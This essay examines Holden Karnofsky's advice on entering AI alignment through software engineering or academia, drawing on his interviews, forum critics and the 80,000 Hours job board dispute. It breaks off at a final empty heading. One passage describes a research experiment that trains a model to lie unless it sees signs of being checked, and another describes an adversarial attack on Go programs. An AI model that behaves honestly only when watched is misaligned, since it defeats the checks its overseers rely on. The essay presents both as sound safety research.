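# Software engineering and academia as routes into AI alignment in Holden Karnofsky's career advice

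## What Karnofsky means by an aptitude

Holden Karnofsky works on AI safety at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and later Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. In June 2021, while running Open Philanthropy, he posted an essay, *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists*, on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Longtermists hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Many of them worry most about advanced AI, so career advice for longtermists is largely about how to get into alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

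80,000 Hours, a nonprofit whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy, already advised these readers on their careers, and mostly encouraged them to aim for a particular role on a particular problem. Karnofsky said that he had spent much less time on the subject than 80,000 Hours had, and the jobs he listed overlapped heavily with theirs. But he wanted people early in their careers to start by looking for a kind of work they could excel at, and to worry less about where it would lead.

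He had been making versions of this argument for eight years. In 80,000 Hours' *Interview with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell* (2013), he split the good a person does at work into two factors:

social impact = E × S

E is how good the person is at the job, and S is how much good each unit of that effectiveness does. Karnofsky argued that people can estimate E fairly well, whereas S has "giant uncertainty bars". Selling tobacco clearly has a worse S than raising money for a great charity, but it is much harder to say whether writing software has a better S than nonprofit fundraising, so he would choose between them based on fit. He added that people who do well early gain status, credentials and contacts, which they can later use in work with a higher S.

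This reasoning overlooks that even a very rough estimate of S deserves weight if the options might differ a hundredfold. Someone who thinks AI will decide how the century goes believes something like that. Karnofsky himself came to hold roughly this view of AI, and his advice allowed for it. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview about the essay, *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), he told Rob Wiblin that a person with two exciting offers, one of them in AI, should take the one in AI.

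In 2014 Karnofsky expanded on the idea of fit, which 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on the importance of personal fit* defines as a person's chance of ultimately excelling at a role if they work hard. He thought most large contributions came from people at the top of their field who noticed something others had missed. Norman Borlaug, for example, was very good at agricultural research, and Karnofsky doubted that any analysis done beforehand would have identified it as the most important cause. In the same month he held a conference call for people who wanted to do good with their careers. *Conference Call on Altruistic Career Choice* (Karnofsky 2014) describes two questions they faced: how to develop their talents into something valuable, and which organisation or cause to give them to. He told the callers, most of whom were early in their careers, to put more of their effort into developing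 their talents.

That summer he applied the thought to Open Philanthropy's list of priority causes. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on cause selection* (2014), he said that the list was for donors and that money is a less precise tool than people. A field such as energy might have all the funding it could use and still have room for another good person, so someone with a strong fit for a cause should not rule it out just because Open Philanthropy had left it off the list.

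### Aptitudes, paths, causes and career capital

In the 2021 essay, Karnofsky uses "aptitude" to mean a cluster of skills that a person can build in many jobs, including jobs with no link to longtermism, and later apply to several problems. He lists nine: building and running organisations, politics and bureaucracy, research on core longtermist questions, communication, entrepreneurship, community building, software engineering, information security, and academia. He thinks he probably missed others.

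A career path has an endpoint, which is a certain role on a certain problem, sometimes at a certain organisation. A cause is the problem, such as AI safety or preventing pandemics. Career capital is 80,000 Hours' term for whatever puts a person in a better position to have impact later, including savings and connections as well as skills. When Wiblin asked, Karnofsky agreed that an aptitude is one kind of career capital. He also agreed that the line between an aptitude and a path is fuzzy, and he sees hardly any difference between them in academia and information security. For example, he said his framework had nothing to add to the advice that someone who wants to be an economics professor should get an economics PhD.

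On the podcast he explained the distinction with two project managers. One hopes to learn skills that will lead to a project management job at an effective altruist organisation. The other plans only to get good at project management and find out whether it suits them. Twenty years later, the effective altruist organisations do not need project managers. But an AI lab (a company or academic group that develops advanced AI systems) has an odd job that did not exist when the two started and requires much the same skills. Whoever does it well gets a say in important decisions.

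Both managers may be equally skilled by then, so the example doesn't prove that planners end up less able. But the planner has been measuring progress towards a job that never came up, while the other manager has been asking every year or so whether to stay in management or try something else.

Joe Carlsmith's career looks a little like this. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, says he joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 to investigate the beliefs behind its choice of causes, and left in 2025 to help design Claude's character. Neither Claude nor Anthropic existed when he began. Still, his team had focused on advanced AI from the start, so he brought knowledge of the problem as well as research skill, and we can't tell from his case which mattered more.

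### Few people know where they will be in ten years

Karnofsky's argument for aptitudes starts from his view that "most people are just wrong" about where their career will be in ten years, and that a plan built around one endpoint is therefore fragile. He has no data on this, but his own career fits the claim rather well. In the 2013 interview he expected to stay at GiveWell "indefinitely", possibly for the rest of his life, though he said he was open to anything. Ten years later he was taking leave from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety, and in January 2025 he joined Anthropic. This is only one example, though, and people who found organisations probably have less predictable careers than most.

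Karnofsky exempts careers with a fixed ladder, where people have to start early and get plenty of help in judging their progress. His claim is also limited because people can correctly predict their future field without predicting their job. Someone who guessed in 2021 that AI would need many more people in ten years could use that guess without knowing their future employer or job title.

### Early success is visible

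If the endpoint is hard to foresee, a person needs something earlier to guide their choices. Karnofsky calls someone "on track" when they show early signs of succeeding at an aptitude, and he describes those signs for most of the nine aptitudes.

| Aptitude | Signs of being on track | How long it takes to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running organisations | Raises, promotions, good reviews; close colleagues who are enthusiastic about the person and are impressive themselves | No figure |
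| Politics and bureaucracy | Fast advancement by the institution's own standards, in work that feels sustainable | Colleagues can often tell after a year |
| Research on longtermist questions | Regular output, several new and valid points, agreement from respected readers, contacts that could lead to funding or a job | A year full-time, or two to three years at a day a week, for an excellent fit |
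| Communication | Success by the standards of the field, or a following for independent work | Two to three years |
| Entrepreneurship | Reasonable finances, no clear disasters, success in attracting talent | The first couple of years; later it becomes a judgement call |
| Community building | Ten or more regular attendees and a handful of very promising members | One to three years |

For software engineering and information security he reuses the tests for organisation building, and for academia those for politics.

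One practical advantage of these tests is that a manager or colleague who has never heard of longtermism can apply most of them. Karnofsky made a similar point in 2014, when he described the search for fit as a kind of hypothesis testing, in which a person guesses that they could become great at some kind of work, tries it, and finds out. Daily work doesn't test a guess about which cause is best in the same way.

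When Wiblin asked why an aptitude should be easier to judge than a path, Karnofsky replied, "I'm not really sure why I think that, to be honest." He had imagined himself as a young person following a plan, and had trouble seeing what he would learn from one year to the next. Doing well in the first year of a twenty-year plan is weak evidence of how year fifteen will go, whereas a project manager who keeps getting promoted will probably keep improving in that role. This reasoning seems right, but it rests on a thought experiment.

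Benjamin Todd, who conducted the 2014 interview on fit for 80,000 Hours, had already raised two difficulties. He said the best-established predictors of success, such as IQ, conscientiousness and grit, apply to jobs in general. If so, a promotion may mostly show that someone is able and hard-working, and reveal little about whether this aptitude suits them better than another. Todd had also tried three options himself and found that asking which he would be best at did not help him much. Karnofsky suspected that psychologists had found general predictors because they are easier to study, but his only evidence against them was his sense of people's particular strengths and weaknesses.

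Todd also worried that people who follow their fit will stick to what they have already done, since that is all they know they are good at. Karnofsky largely agreed, and said that by fit he meant something closer to a path that could realistically end in "superstardom" than to a job someone performs well now. But promotions and reviews are evidence of current performance, so they are most useful as a warning to people who keep stalling, who have good reason to try another aptitude. They are weaker evidence of how far someone could go than a person who keeps getting promoted might think.

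### Skills carry over when the cause changes

Karnofsky puts skills ahead of causes because people get locked into their skills. In 2014 he gave the example of a tobacco salesperson who becomes very good at selling and can move to charity fundraising at any time. Becoming great at some other skill would take far longer. Someone who waits ten years to choose a cause also has ten more years of information about which causes matter.

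Once a person is very good at their work, wants to keep doing it and has stopped growing much, Karnofsky changes his advice and tells them to find a way to work on AI. He picked the nine aptitudes because each seemed likely to be useful, and he would steer most people away from careers in entertainment, where far too many people want the same few jobs.

Todd doubted that everything a person gains at work transfers to other jobs as easily as a sales technique, because jobs at GiveWell, a consultancy and an art gallery bring very different contacts. Karnofsky answered that doing well at a high-status organisation brings a good network anyway, and that GiveWell had introduced him to people in many industries.

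In 2021 Wiblin made the related point that people without deep experience of AI, biosecurity or international relations find it harder to enter those fields, because they don't know the people or the background that everyone there knows. He concluded that knowledge of a field is to some extent an aptitude of its own. Karnofsky agreed for some aptitudes only. A policy adviser on AI must eventually become an expert on AI, but could spend the first few years on another subject. Many government posts require experience only in a broad area such as science and technology, and managers may never need the expertise. He said that many of the best AI scientists he knew had been biologists or physicists and had caught up "frighteningly quickly". His wife, Daniela Amodei, learned to manage people at technology companies before she co-founded Anthropic, and he thought she would have done less well if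 she had started in AI.

Karnofsky's examples are people he knows who made the move and did well. He is much less likely to know a biologist who tried to enter AI research and failed, so his examples show that such moves are possible but not how often they work. His answer to Wiblin also leaves open how large the barrier is for each role, which someone choosing an aptitude would want to know for the roles they are considering.

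### What remains for people who never get a direct job

Direct work is a job spent on the problem itself, rather than on donating or building skills. In 2021 Karnofsky warned that there were few direct jobs on longtermist problems and that building one of his aptitudes did not guarantee such a job. His essay therefore includes a fallback, which he calls "aptitude-agnostic" because it works for people with any skill. They can share longtermist ideas with friends and colleagues, host events or improve them by attending, tell the community what puts people off, and be longtermists whom outsiders admire. He also lists raising children and donating, though he says effective altruists had probably overemphasised earning money to give away.

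Staying ready to switch is the most demanding item on the list. Karnofsky imagines a successful person who learns that their work matters to the long-run future after all, provided they join a strange organisation, take a large pay cut and perhaps move house. Most people in a comfortable position would refuse. He thinks that being someone who accepts takes savings, deliberate psychological preparation and enough contact with longtermists not to be lost among them. He guesses that a person who excels at their work and is truly ready to switch will often have a higher expected impact than someone barely hanging on to a job that looks like a top priority. The comparison depends on how likely the skill is to become useful and how likely the person is to switch if it does, but he doesn't estimate either probability.

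By 2025 Karnofsky thought the supply of work had changed. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast episode recorded that July, he listed 39 projects he wanted to see happen, and said that AI safety needed legal, policy, security and operations people as well as machine learning researchers. "Whatever your skills are, there is probably a way to use them," Wiblin quotes him as saying. He still advised people to choose by personal fit when estimates of impact are noisy. If he is right, people who spent 2021 building a skill elsewhere and keeping themselves ready now have something to switch to, though a useful project does not always have a job opening. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, which is a reason to treat his enthusiasm for work at AI companies with some caution.

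### Long preparation or readiness for a crisis

Linch, a commenter on the essay, thought that readiness might matter more than years of preparation. Linch argued that a lot of exceptional success in new fields comes from short, perhaps unsustainably intense bursts of work. People did very well in early cryptocurrency trading because they were talented, saw the opportunity and rearranged their lives to take it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, amateur forecasters and the independent modeller Youyang Gu seemed to Linch to have mostly beaten established experts. Linch added that fairly junior people were doing much of the most important work in AI safety, and expected a crisis over AI to reward competent people who would drop everything for a task outside their speciality. On this view, the way to prepare is sometimes to do such work now, in less important emergencies. Someone who climbs steadily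 in a competitive profession may be too absorbed in it to notice the opportunity.

Karnofsky agreed that people can rise quickly to the top of a neglected new area, and that AI safety research was such an area in 2021. But he doubted that the areas that matter most for the long-run future would reliably be like that. In a crisis, he expected openings for people who were already senior in AI labs or government, could run large projects, had big audiences, or had spent years working with large AI models or studying the main risks. He thought those openings would be closed to a generalist who had just dropped everything. He also doubted that anyone needs practice at dropping everything, so long as they are not too attached to their current job.

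Another commenter qualified both positions, pointing out that several of the successful cryptocurrency traders had already been excellent at something relevant, and that upending one's life at short notice may itself be a skill that improves with practice. Linch accepted both points. The remaining disagreement is about how much of a crisis takes place in areas too new to have experts. Linch's advice is better where nobody has a head start, but it gets worse as a field ages, because the senior posts fill up and people gain experience with the systems.

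### The reader who carried on as before

Another commenter, writing about six months after reading the essay, judged that it had probably been net-negative for their plans because it had given them the idea that they could carry on much as before while paying slightly more attention to a few aptitudes. They had come to think this was a bad plan that had little chance of getting AI alignment solved if many people adopted it. They wanted people to work out which skills the future needs and then acquire those. They thought building general skills was safe advice for a large group, but that an exceptional person should aim directly at the goal and accept a high risk of failure. They also warned readers to be suspicious of any career advice that recommends what they already planned to do.

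The commenter did not reject the framework entirely. They had not reread the essay, and they admitted that they were now investing too little in skills for the long run. Their picture of it as cautious advice also fits poorly with Karnofsky's earlier interviews, where he wanted people to look for work in which they could become superstars. But they had found a real weakness in the framework. Karnofsky tells readers to take their intuitions seriously when they choose an aptitude, and he said on the podcast that in career conversations he had often "just given people permission to do what they wanted to do anyway". People can use his on-track tests to recognize when to leave work they are bad at, but none of the tests would show someone who is doing well and enjoying their work that alignment research has no use for it.

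Karnofsky closed the essay by discouraging readers from taking anyone's advice, by which he meant making a radically different decision because of what they think a particular person would want. He wrote that careers are too personal, and that an adviser can easily miss something important about someone's character or situation. He was nervous about advising even people he knew well, and more so about advising strangers on the internet. In 2014 he had also disclaimed any expertise, and said he would have given very different advice to people whose profiles differed from his callers'.

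## How software engineering feeds alignment work

Software engineering suits Karnofsky's framework because people can learn it at almost any company and later use it at an AI lab. In the 2021 essay he gave four uses for it. Engineers can work directly on alignment research, and he named Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, as places with such jobs. They can build large AI systems that a cautious lab then studies. They can help other organisations that do a lot of analysis, for example in politics. They can also donate, because the work pays well, especially for those who join a successful startup early.

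Analysis for other organisations and donating are less directly connected to alignment. Karnofsky thought biosecurity groups might need engineers one day, but he knew of no examples. He wrote in *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (Karnofsky 2023) that there were few obvious places to donate, and that he would consider investing the money so that it would grow if AI became much more capable. He expected more funding opportunities later, partly because safety research would need access to larger and more expensive models.

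### What a research engineer does

A research engineer builds and runs the software and experiments that AI research depends on. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, Andy Jones (2021) explained why alignment had come to need research engineers. Safety researchers could previously do little more than predict what might go wrong with advanced AI. In May 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that did surprisingly well at a wide range of tasks, and researchers could then look for some of the same problems in a real system and try to fix them. Their experiments needed custom software of hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines, and few people in AI safety had learned to manage projects that large.

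In 2023, Karnofsky wanted to see an experiment modelled on medical research, in which scientists give mice cancer to find out whether they can cure it. A team trains a model to deceive people, then checks which kinds of training produce deception and whether existing safety methods remove it. Suppose the team wants a model that answers honestly when it sees signs that someone will check, and lies otherwise. An engineer writes code to generate thousands of examples of both behaviours and trains the model on them, using many processors at once. The engineer then builds a test to put the same questions to the model with and without the signs of checking, and counts the lies. After applying a safety method, the engineer runs the test again. The engineer also repeats the procedure several times and compares the results with an untouched model, in case the lying fell by chance or the model became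 worse at answering. If a bug marks evasive answers as honest, the team could wrongly conclude that the safety method works.

In 2024 OpenAI advertised for an alignment researcher to do similar work: writing fast code for training models, running experiments to find out which changes are real improvements, and building interfaces through which workers interact with the models. The title was "researcher", but Jones had already written that Anthropic drew no hard line between researchers and engineers, and that the distinction was fading at every industrial lab he knew. He thought many engineers still pictured researchers inventing prototypes and leaving someone else to clean them up. Some therefore applied for research jobs, where employers judged them on things other than their strengths. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises engineers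 to help with whatever their team is neglecting and to practise writing, because some people get jobs through their posts on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish.

### Learning to be an engineer

Karnofsky thought that almost any software engineering job was a good way to build the aptitude, and the more talented the colleagues, the better. Beginners could start at a coding school such as App Academy or Lambda School, though he guessed that DeepMind and OpenAI would want only the top few percent of students.

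Lambda School renamed itself BloomTech in 2022. In April 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found that the school had advertised that 71 to 86% of students got jobs within six months of graduating, while telling investors the figure was closer to 50%. The CFPB also found that the school had told students their "income share" agreements were not loans, although they carried an average finance charge of about $4,000. The school closed on 31 December 2025, according to the California Office of Student Assistance and Relief's *School Closure Information for Bloom Institute of Technology*.

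App Academy still takes students, but in *Looking Towards 2024 and Beyond* (2023) it announced that it was cutting 31% of its staff, and blamed falling interest in coding schools and a harder job market for engineers. It now runs its course with another school, Coding Temple, and teaches students to build applications on top of AI models, which is quite different from training the models or running experiments on them.

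Jones wanted people who could write a substantial change to a major machine learning library and have its maintainers accept it, or who could reach that point with a month or two of effort. He also asked for their views on AI and the future, and looked for a nuanced answer. In a later comment, he attributed the shortage partly to engineers not knowing about the jobs, and otherwise to Anthropic's very high bar and its need for people with experience of numerical computing and distributed systems (programs that run across many machines). He thought someone who already knew calculus, linear algebra and probability could pick up machine learning in a few months of full-time study.

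This qualifies Karnofsky's advice, because almost any engineering job will show someone whether they are a strong engineer, but a job building ordinary websites gives little of the experience Jones was looking for. Someone who hopes to move into alignment later would do better in a job that involves large amounts of computation, even one unrelated to AI.

### Building systems for a cautious lab to study

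Karnofsky said that building large AI systems for a lab could "arguably" be good, but only if the lab put reducing AI risk above its other goals. That meant being careful about publicising and releasing its systems, studying them heavily and using them for alignment research. His examples of large AI systems were GPT-3 and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II.

Applicants can't easily tell whether a lab meets this condition, and a lab that meets it one year may not the next. In *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI safety strategy*, Mathews and Goldman (2025) report that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020 partly because they thought it was becoming too commercial and neglecting safety research. An engineer who reaches the same conclusion can also leave, but the company keeps the system they helped build.

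In 2023 Karnofsky admitted that a lab needs money and leading systems for its caution to make much difference, but that the effort to stay ahead competes with that caution. He thought it could be very hard to do both.

The main objection is that engineers who make AI more powerful bring its dangers closer and leave alignment researchers less time to prevent them. In 2023 Karnofsky wrote that some people thought jobs outside safety and security at AI companies did more harm than good for this reason, a view he called "a pretty reasonable take". But he also imagined a Company X that would release powerful AI more carefully than its rivals and use it to automate alignment research. Someone who believed a real company would do this might think it acceptable for the company to speed up AI. He added that valued employees can influence a company by speaking up, but he generally advised against taking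 a job mainly for that reason.

People can judge this work very differently, as Tom Brown's career shows. In 2021 Karnofsky gave Brown and Catherine Olsson as examples of engineers who had worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and Anthropic. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critical essay on the same forum, includes Brown in the small group whose technical work on GPT models helped to speed up AI. Whether that work did more good than harm depends on what would have happened without it. If another lab would have built a similar model a few months later, Brown's work sped up AI only slightly and gave safety researchers something to study, but if it set off a race, it sped up AI much more. Karnofsky's condition about the lab's priorities doesn't settle this, because a careful lab can still provoke less careful ones.

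### The dispute over the 80,000 Hours job board

80,000 Hours has had to make this judgement in public because it runs a job board of openings it thinks can help with pressing problems. In early 2024, a critic complained that the board listed jobs with little visible connection to safety, including IT support at OpenAI and a prompt engineering role at Anthropic. The critic thought 80,000 Hours was sending talented engineers to the labs and making the labs look responsible, while most applicants knew little about the labs' history. 80,000 Hours removed one software engineering job that looked too much like work on making AI more powerful. It otherwise disagreed, replying that even a job outside safety at a leading lab could be the best next step for some readers.

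That summer another forum user asked it to drop OpenAI. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. According to the critic, the team received far less than that, and OpenAI disbanded it when its co-leader Jan Leike left. The company had also widely used agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. The critic accepted that a few people might do good there, but thought this took skill and knowledge of the company that a job board could not check for.

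The board's manager had also lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, and had already limited the board's OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. The manager thought security jobs were worth doing even at a reckless company, because the situation would be worse if its models leaked. But a listing was not an endorsement of the employer, and the board later changed its disclaimers to make this clearer.

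The critic then asked how 80,000 Hours would recognise a job that was about safety in name only. They gave the example of OpenAI's advertisement for an alignment researcher, and put a 60% chance on the job really being about making AI more powerful, with only token attention to alignment. The manager relied on each team's stated purpose, and would stop listing a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year or its purpose became less about safety. These tests are better than trusting a job title, but engineers could spend most of a year on the wrong work before the job board noticed, and a team can publish good research that its company ignores when deciding what to release.

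In a later exchange, another critic argued that nobody had shown people could control superintelligent AI, so safety teams only made dangerous companies look safe. The manager replied that the board did not list jobs making AI more powerful at the leading companies. It also would not list a job the manager considered harmful, even if the board's readers might do less damage in it than someone else. This policy excludes most of the jobs Karnofsky had in mind when he wrote about building large systems for a cautious lab. It leaves engineers plenty of other work at the same companies, but anyone who thinks all work there is harmful will still object.

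### Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic

Karnofsky has strong personal reasons to think well of Anthropic, one candidate for Company X. His wife is its president, and he disclosed in a footnote to his 2023 list, and again in 2024, that she had also worked at OpenAI and held shares in both companies. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and Mathews and Goldman report that he once shared a home with his wife's brother, Dario Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive.

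Karnofsky is a member of technical staff at Anthropic, where he works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, he had previously written about voluntary commitments of this kind at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

Karnofsky has said that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He also believes that nearly all the policies he advocates would reduce the value of his family's shares, if they affected it at all. This is some reassurance about his policy views, but less about his career advice, since Anthropic gains when good engineers decide that a careful AI company is worth joining. His reasoning about Company X may still be right, but someone with less at stake would be a better source for an opinion of any particular company.

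### How demand for engineers has changed

Jones had written in November 2021 that a shortage of engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work, and that several other safety organisations had told him the same. He was recruiting at the time, but he was also struggling to fill the jobs he described. In the comments under his post, Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment group, said that it had received 500 applications for 30 places on a machine learning course and was turning away many people who seemed very promising. A self-taught web programmer complained of spending four frustrating years looking for a way into the field. Plenty of people wanted to do the work, but few of them met Anthropic's bar and there were not many places to train.

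Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) extended Jones's appeal to web developers, designers, product managers and founders. In his 2023 list, Karnofsky described a substantial need for engineers and expected it to grow. He said the jobs required a lot of talent but not necessarily years of experience or a particular degree. He also thought one more good person in information security might help as much as one more in alignment. AI companies had trouble hiring for security, and newcomers could learn from the large security profession outside AI.

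By 2024 Karnofsky could point to specific openings. In *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, he called software engineering "especially valuable right now" and thought many of the jobs required no experience of AI. Besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, he listed the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and METR, a nonprofit that does similar work. Many of the jobs involved building evals, which are tests of what a model can do. For example, an evaluator might ask a model how to make a biological weapon and score the answer for detail and accuracy. Karnofsky hoped that worrying results would eventually oblige companies to add protections or stop training.

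These jobs gave engineers a way to help without building more powerful models, so much of the objection to lab work doesn't apply to them. But Karnofsky chose the employers mainly for having at least ten openings on the 80,000 Hours job board, so his list shows that the jobs existed but not how many people were competing for each one.

Since then, employers and advisers have talked less about engineers in particular, and Karnofsky's own 2025 list of projects included work for people with many other skills. Two AI safety organisations have started a residency for generalists because they think that shortages of managers, operators and founders are among the field's largest, and that ambitious young people take research fellowships even when research doesn't suit them. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, writes in a comment collected in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*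 that many applicants with great credentials still fail to get jobs because they lack a particular skill or enough knowledge of AI safety. He adds that organisations that need more people don't always have the managers to take them on. An engineer who can also manage others helps with the shortage of managers, and Karnofsky gave this combination as an example of a useful hybrid in 2021.

### What AI has not replaced

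AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so coding skill is worth less by itself than when Jones made his appeal. AI agents could probably now do much of the training and testing in the experiment on deliberate deception described earlier. Someone would still have to judge, without a simple score to rely on, whether a model deliberately trained to lie resembles one that learns to lie by accident.

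If that is right, alignment teams should most want engineers who can choose useful experiments and judge what the results mean. In 2023, Karnofsky's list of suggestions included a related one for researchers. He thought most people in alignment considered much of their colleagues' work useless at best, and he advised researchers to stop every few months and spend a day thinking about how their own work was supposed to help. Engineers used to develop this judgement partly by building other people's experiments, and newcomers may get fewer chances as agents take over that work.

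## How an academic career feeds alignment work

Academics have to choose a field early, earn a PhD in it, take further research posts and publish enough to compete for a permanent job as a professor. Software engineers can decide later where to use their skills. Karnofsky counts academia as an aptitude but says it is also a career path because the steps are so well defined.

Academia is the hard case for Karnofsky's framework because it requires people to commit for about ten years, and he argues that people rarely know where they will be in ten years. He answers that academics get plenty of advice about their progress and, like people in government, can judge it by how quickly they rise by their institution's standards. That test is sensible for a future professor but less informative for someone who plans to leave for an AI lab, which may not value the same things as a university department.

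### What a professor can do for alignment

Karnofsky lists five ways an academic can be useful: researching key questions, raising a topic's standing in their field, advising policymakers and the public, teaching, and using their training to get a job elsewhere. One of his examples is Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley.

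CHAI's research includes assistance games, in which a person and a machine share a goal but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to learn the goal from what the person says and does, which gives it a reason to accept correction. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, counts 32 papers by CHAI's student researchers in the year to April 2023, on assistance games and other subjects, such as how to break existing AI systems.

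Russell could also raise the standing of alignment because he was already eminent in AI. He had been a professor at Berkeley for about thirty years when he founded CHAI in 2016, and in 2022 he won a major international prize for his career in AI research. Other AI researchers could not easily dismiss his worries as an outsider's. His career supports Karnofsky's advice to succeed by a field's own standards first, but someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years cannot plan on thirty years of preparation.

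As an adviser, Russell met the staff of three US senators in early 2023 and attended a meeting on AI at 10 Downing Street. He also reports that he was instrumental in getting the European Union's AI Act to treat recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what people see online, as "high-risk". A draft of the Act did so, but the law the EU adopted in 2024 left social media recommender systems off its high-risk list.

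Karnofsky had in mind teaching courses on effective altruism and longtermism, but an academic can also change what students learn in ordinary courses. Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the standard AI textbook, and in its fourth edition they stopped assuming that a machine fully knows the objective it should pursue, so students who have never heard of longtermism encounter a central problem in alignment. Professors also train PhD students, some of whom go on to work at AI labs.

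### From a university to an AI lab

Karnofsky thought AI was perhaps the best example of a field that creates opportunities outside academia. He wrote that people who study AI and have impressive early accomplishments, even before they finish a PhD, can become scientists at a private lab.

A PhD gives students time to produce research that an employer can judge. A student joins a group, works on a problem with more experienced people and presents the results at conferences that AI lab researchers also attend. By the third or fourth year, an AI lab can read the student's papers and ask the co-authors what the student contributed.

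Adam Gleave and Michael Dennis took roughly this route. As PhD students at CHAI, they worked with Russell and others on an attack against Go programs that played better than any human. The team trained another program to look for weaknesses in them. It won by tricking its opponent into blunders, with a strategy that Russell describes as silly and says no human would fall for. The result mattered for safety because it showed that a system can be superhuman on average and still fail badly when someone looks for its weak points. After their PhDs, Dennis went to DeepMind and Gleave to FAR.ai, a new AI safety research organisation. The other two CHAI students who graduated that year stayed in academia, one as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and the other as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley.

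An earlier CHAI announcement (2021) shows a similar mixture. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had written his thesis on alignment, became an assistant professor at MIT, and Karthika Mohan became one at Oregon State University. Thanard Kurutach went to the self-driving car company Cruise, which shows that a job in industry is not always a job in alignment. Of the nine people in the two lists, five stayed at universities and four left. CHAI chooses its students from a very strong pool, so their success is weak evidence about the prospects of a typical PhD student.

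Two of the nine, Steven Wang and Cody Wild, had worked at CHAI as research engineers. Wild went on to Google Research, and Wang started a master's degree. Jobs like theirs let people find out whether they enjoy academic research before committing to a PhD.

A research job at a lab does not always require a PhD. Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and built up its research on the inner workings of neural networks, has no university degree. He is an unusual case, though, and most people without a PhD would need another way to show that they can do original research. It is hard to tell whether labs still hire mainly PhDs for research posts, because AI companies rarely publish their researchers' qualifications.

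This matters for students who get a good offer before they finish. On the podcast, Wiblin said some people who could already have become AI safety researchers had gone into consulting or other unrelated work because 80,000 Hours had told them to build career capital. He thought people who can get the right job now should take it, and Karnofsky generally agreed. By the same reasoning, a student whose early papers have led to the right alignment job has less to gain from the rest of the PhD. The main exception is someone who may want to become a professor later, since few universities will consider a candidate without a doctorate.

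### Choosing a topic

Karnofsky advised academics to put a lot of weight on traditional success when choosing a field and projects within it. He did not want them to try too hard early in their careers to produce work directly relevant to longtermism.

On the podcast he said that someone who could do either AI or statistics, but loved statistics and was full of ideas about it, should do statistics. He added, "For all you know, it's going to make you a better AI researcher". He suggested that the physicists and biologists who had moved into AI brought scientific habits that complemented those of people trained in machine learning. He also doubted that he would have gained much by starting in AI himself. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, was not yet dominant when he was 23, so he would have been working on approaches that later turned out not to be very useful.

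These are good reasons for someone who excels in another subject not to leave it for a mediocre start in AI. They apply best to subjects that teach a lot of mathematics, programming or experimental design. A physicist who has spent years fitting models to noisy data can use much of that skill in machine learning, while a historian would have far more to learn before doing technical alignment research.

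Students already in AI can often work on alignment and still succeed by conventional academic standards. CHAI's students, for example, published work at NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, on how machines learn what people want. If two projects are equally interesting and a supervisor can help with both, a student who cares about alignment loses nothing by choosing the more relevant one. Karnofsky's advice is more useful in fields where alignment is still a marginal subject and a student who works on it may struggle to find a supervisor or a job.

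### Regret over PhDs

Linch, the commenter who argued for readiness over long preparation, also questioned whether conventional success had served longtermists well. Among the longtermists Linch knew, more than 60% of those with PhDs from top universities and more than 80% of those with medical degrees regretted completing their degrees.

Linch called this anecdotal and did not say how many people it covered. Linch added that it might not count against Karnofsky, because many of these people did research on longtermist questions, where conventional success may be a weaker sign of ability, and some may have been wrong to think their degree was a mistake. Regret is hard to interpret because people are comparing their degree with an alternative they never tried. Linch also suspected that effective altruists outside the San Francisco Bay Area valued PhDs more, and asked another commenter, whose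 friends were mostly in Oxford, to check. Even so, a regret rate near 60% should worry someone about to spend five or six years on a degree.

Karnofsky replied that he had not meant to tell people to collect the most impressive credentials they could. He was "generally pretty skeptical by default of advanced degrees" unless someone was confident they wanted a career that required one. In the essay he had already warned people interested in government that they could spend a long time in graduate school without learning much about the career they were preparing for, and suggested they might try a junior job first.

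The other commenter thought the main test was whether people were learning a lot, working near the limit of their abilities and impressing those around them. Some PhDs provide this, but others can involve a poor supervisor, or tasks that are too easy or use only a narrow set of skills. A student in that position might still publish enough to look on track. Karnofsky's test of advancement would not reveal this problem, so PhD students should also ask whether they are still improving.

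The reply leaves people who want to do alignment research at a lab in an awkward position, because a PhD would help them but may not be necessary. The time a PhD takes is also a bigger drawback than it looked in 2021. A student who read the essay and began a PhD that autumn would be finishing about now, in a field where AI systems already do part of the research. Someone who starts today has to guess what a lab will want from a new scientist in 2031 or 2032.

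### Academic alignment research in 2026

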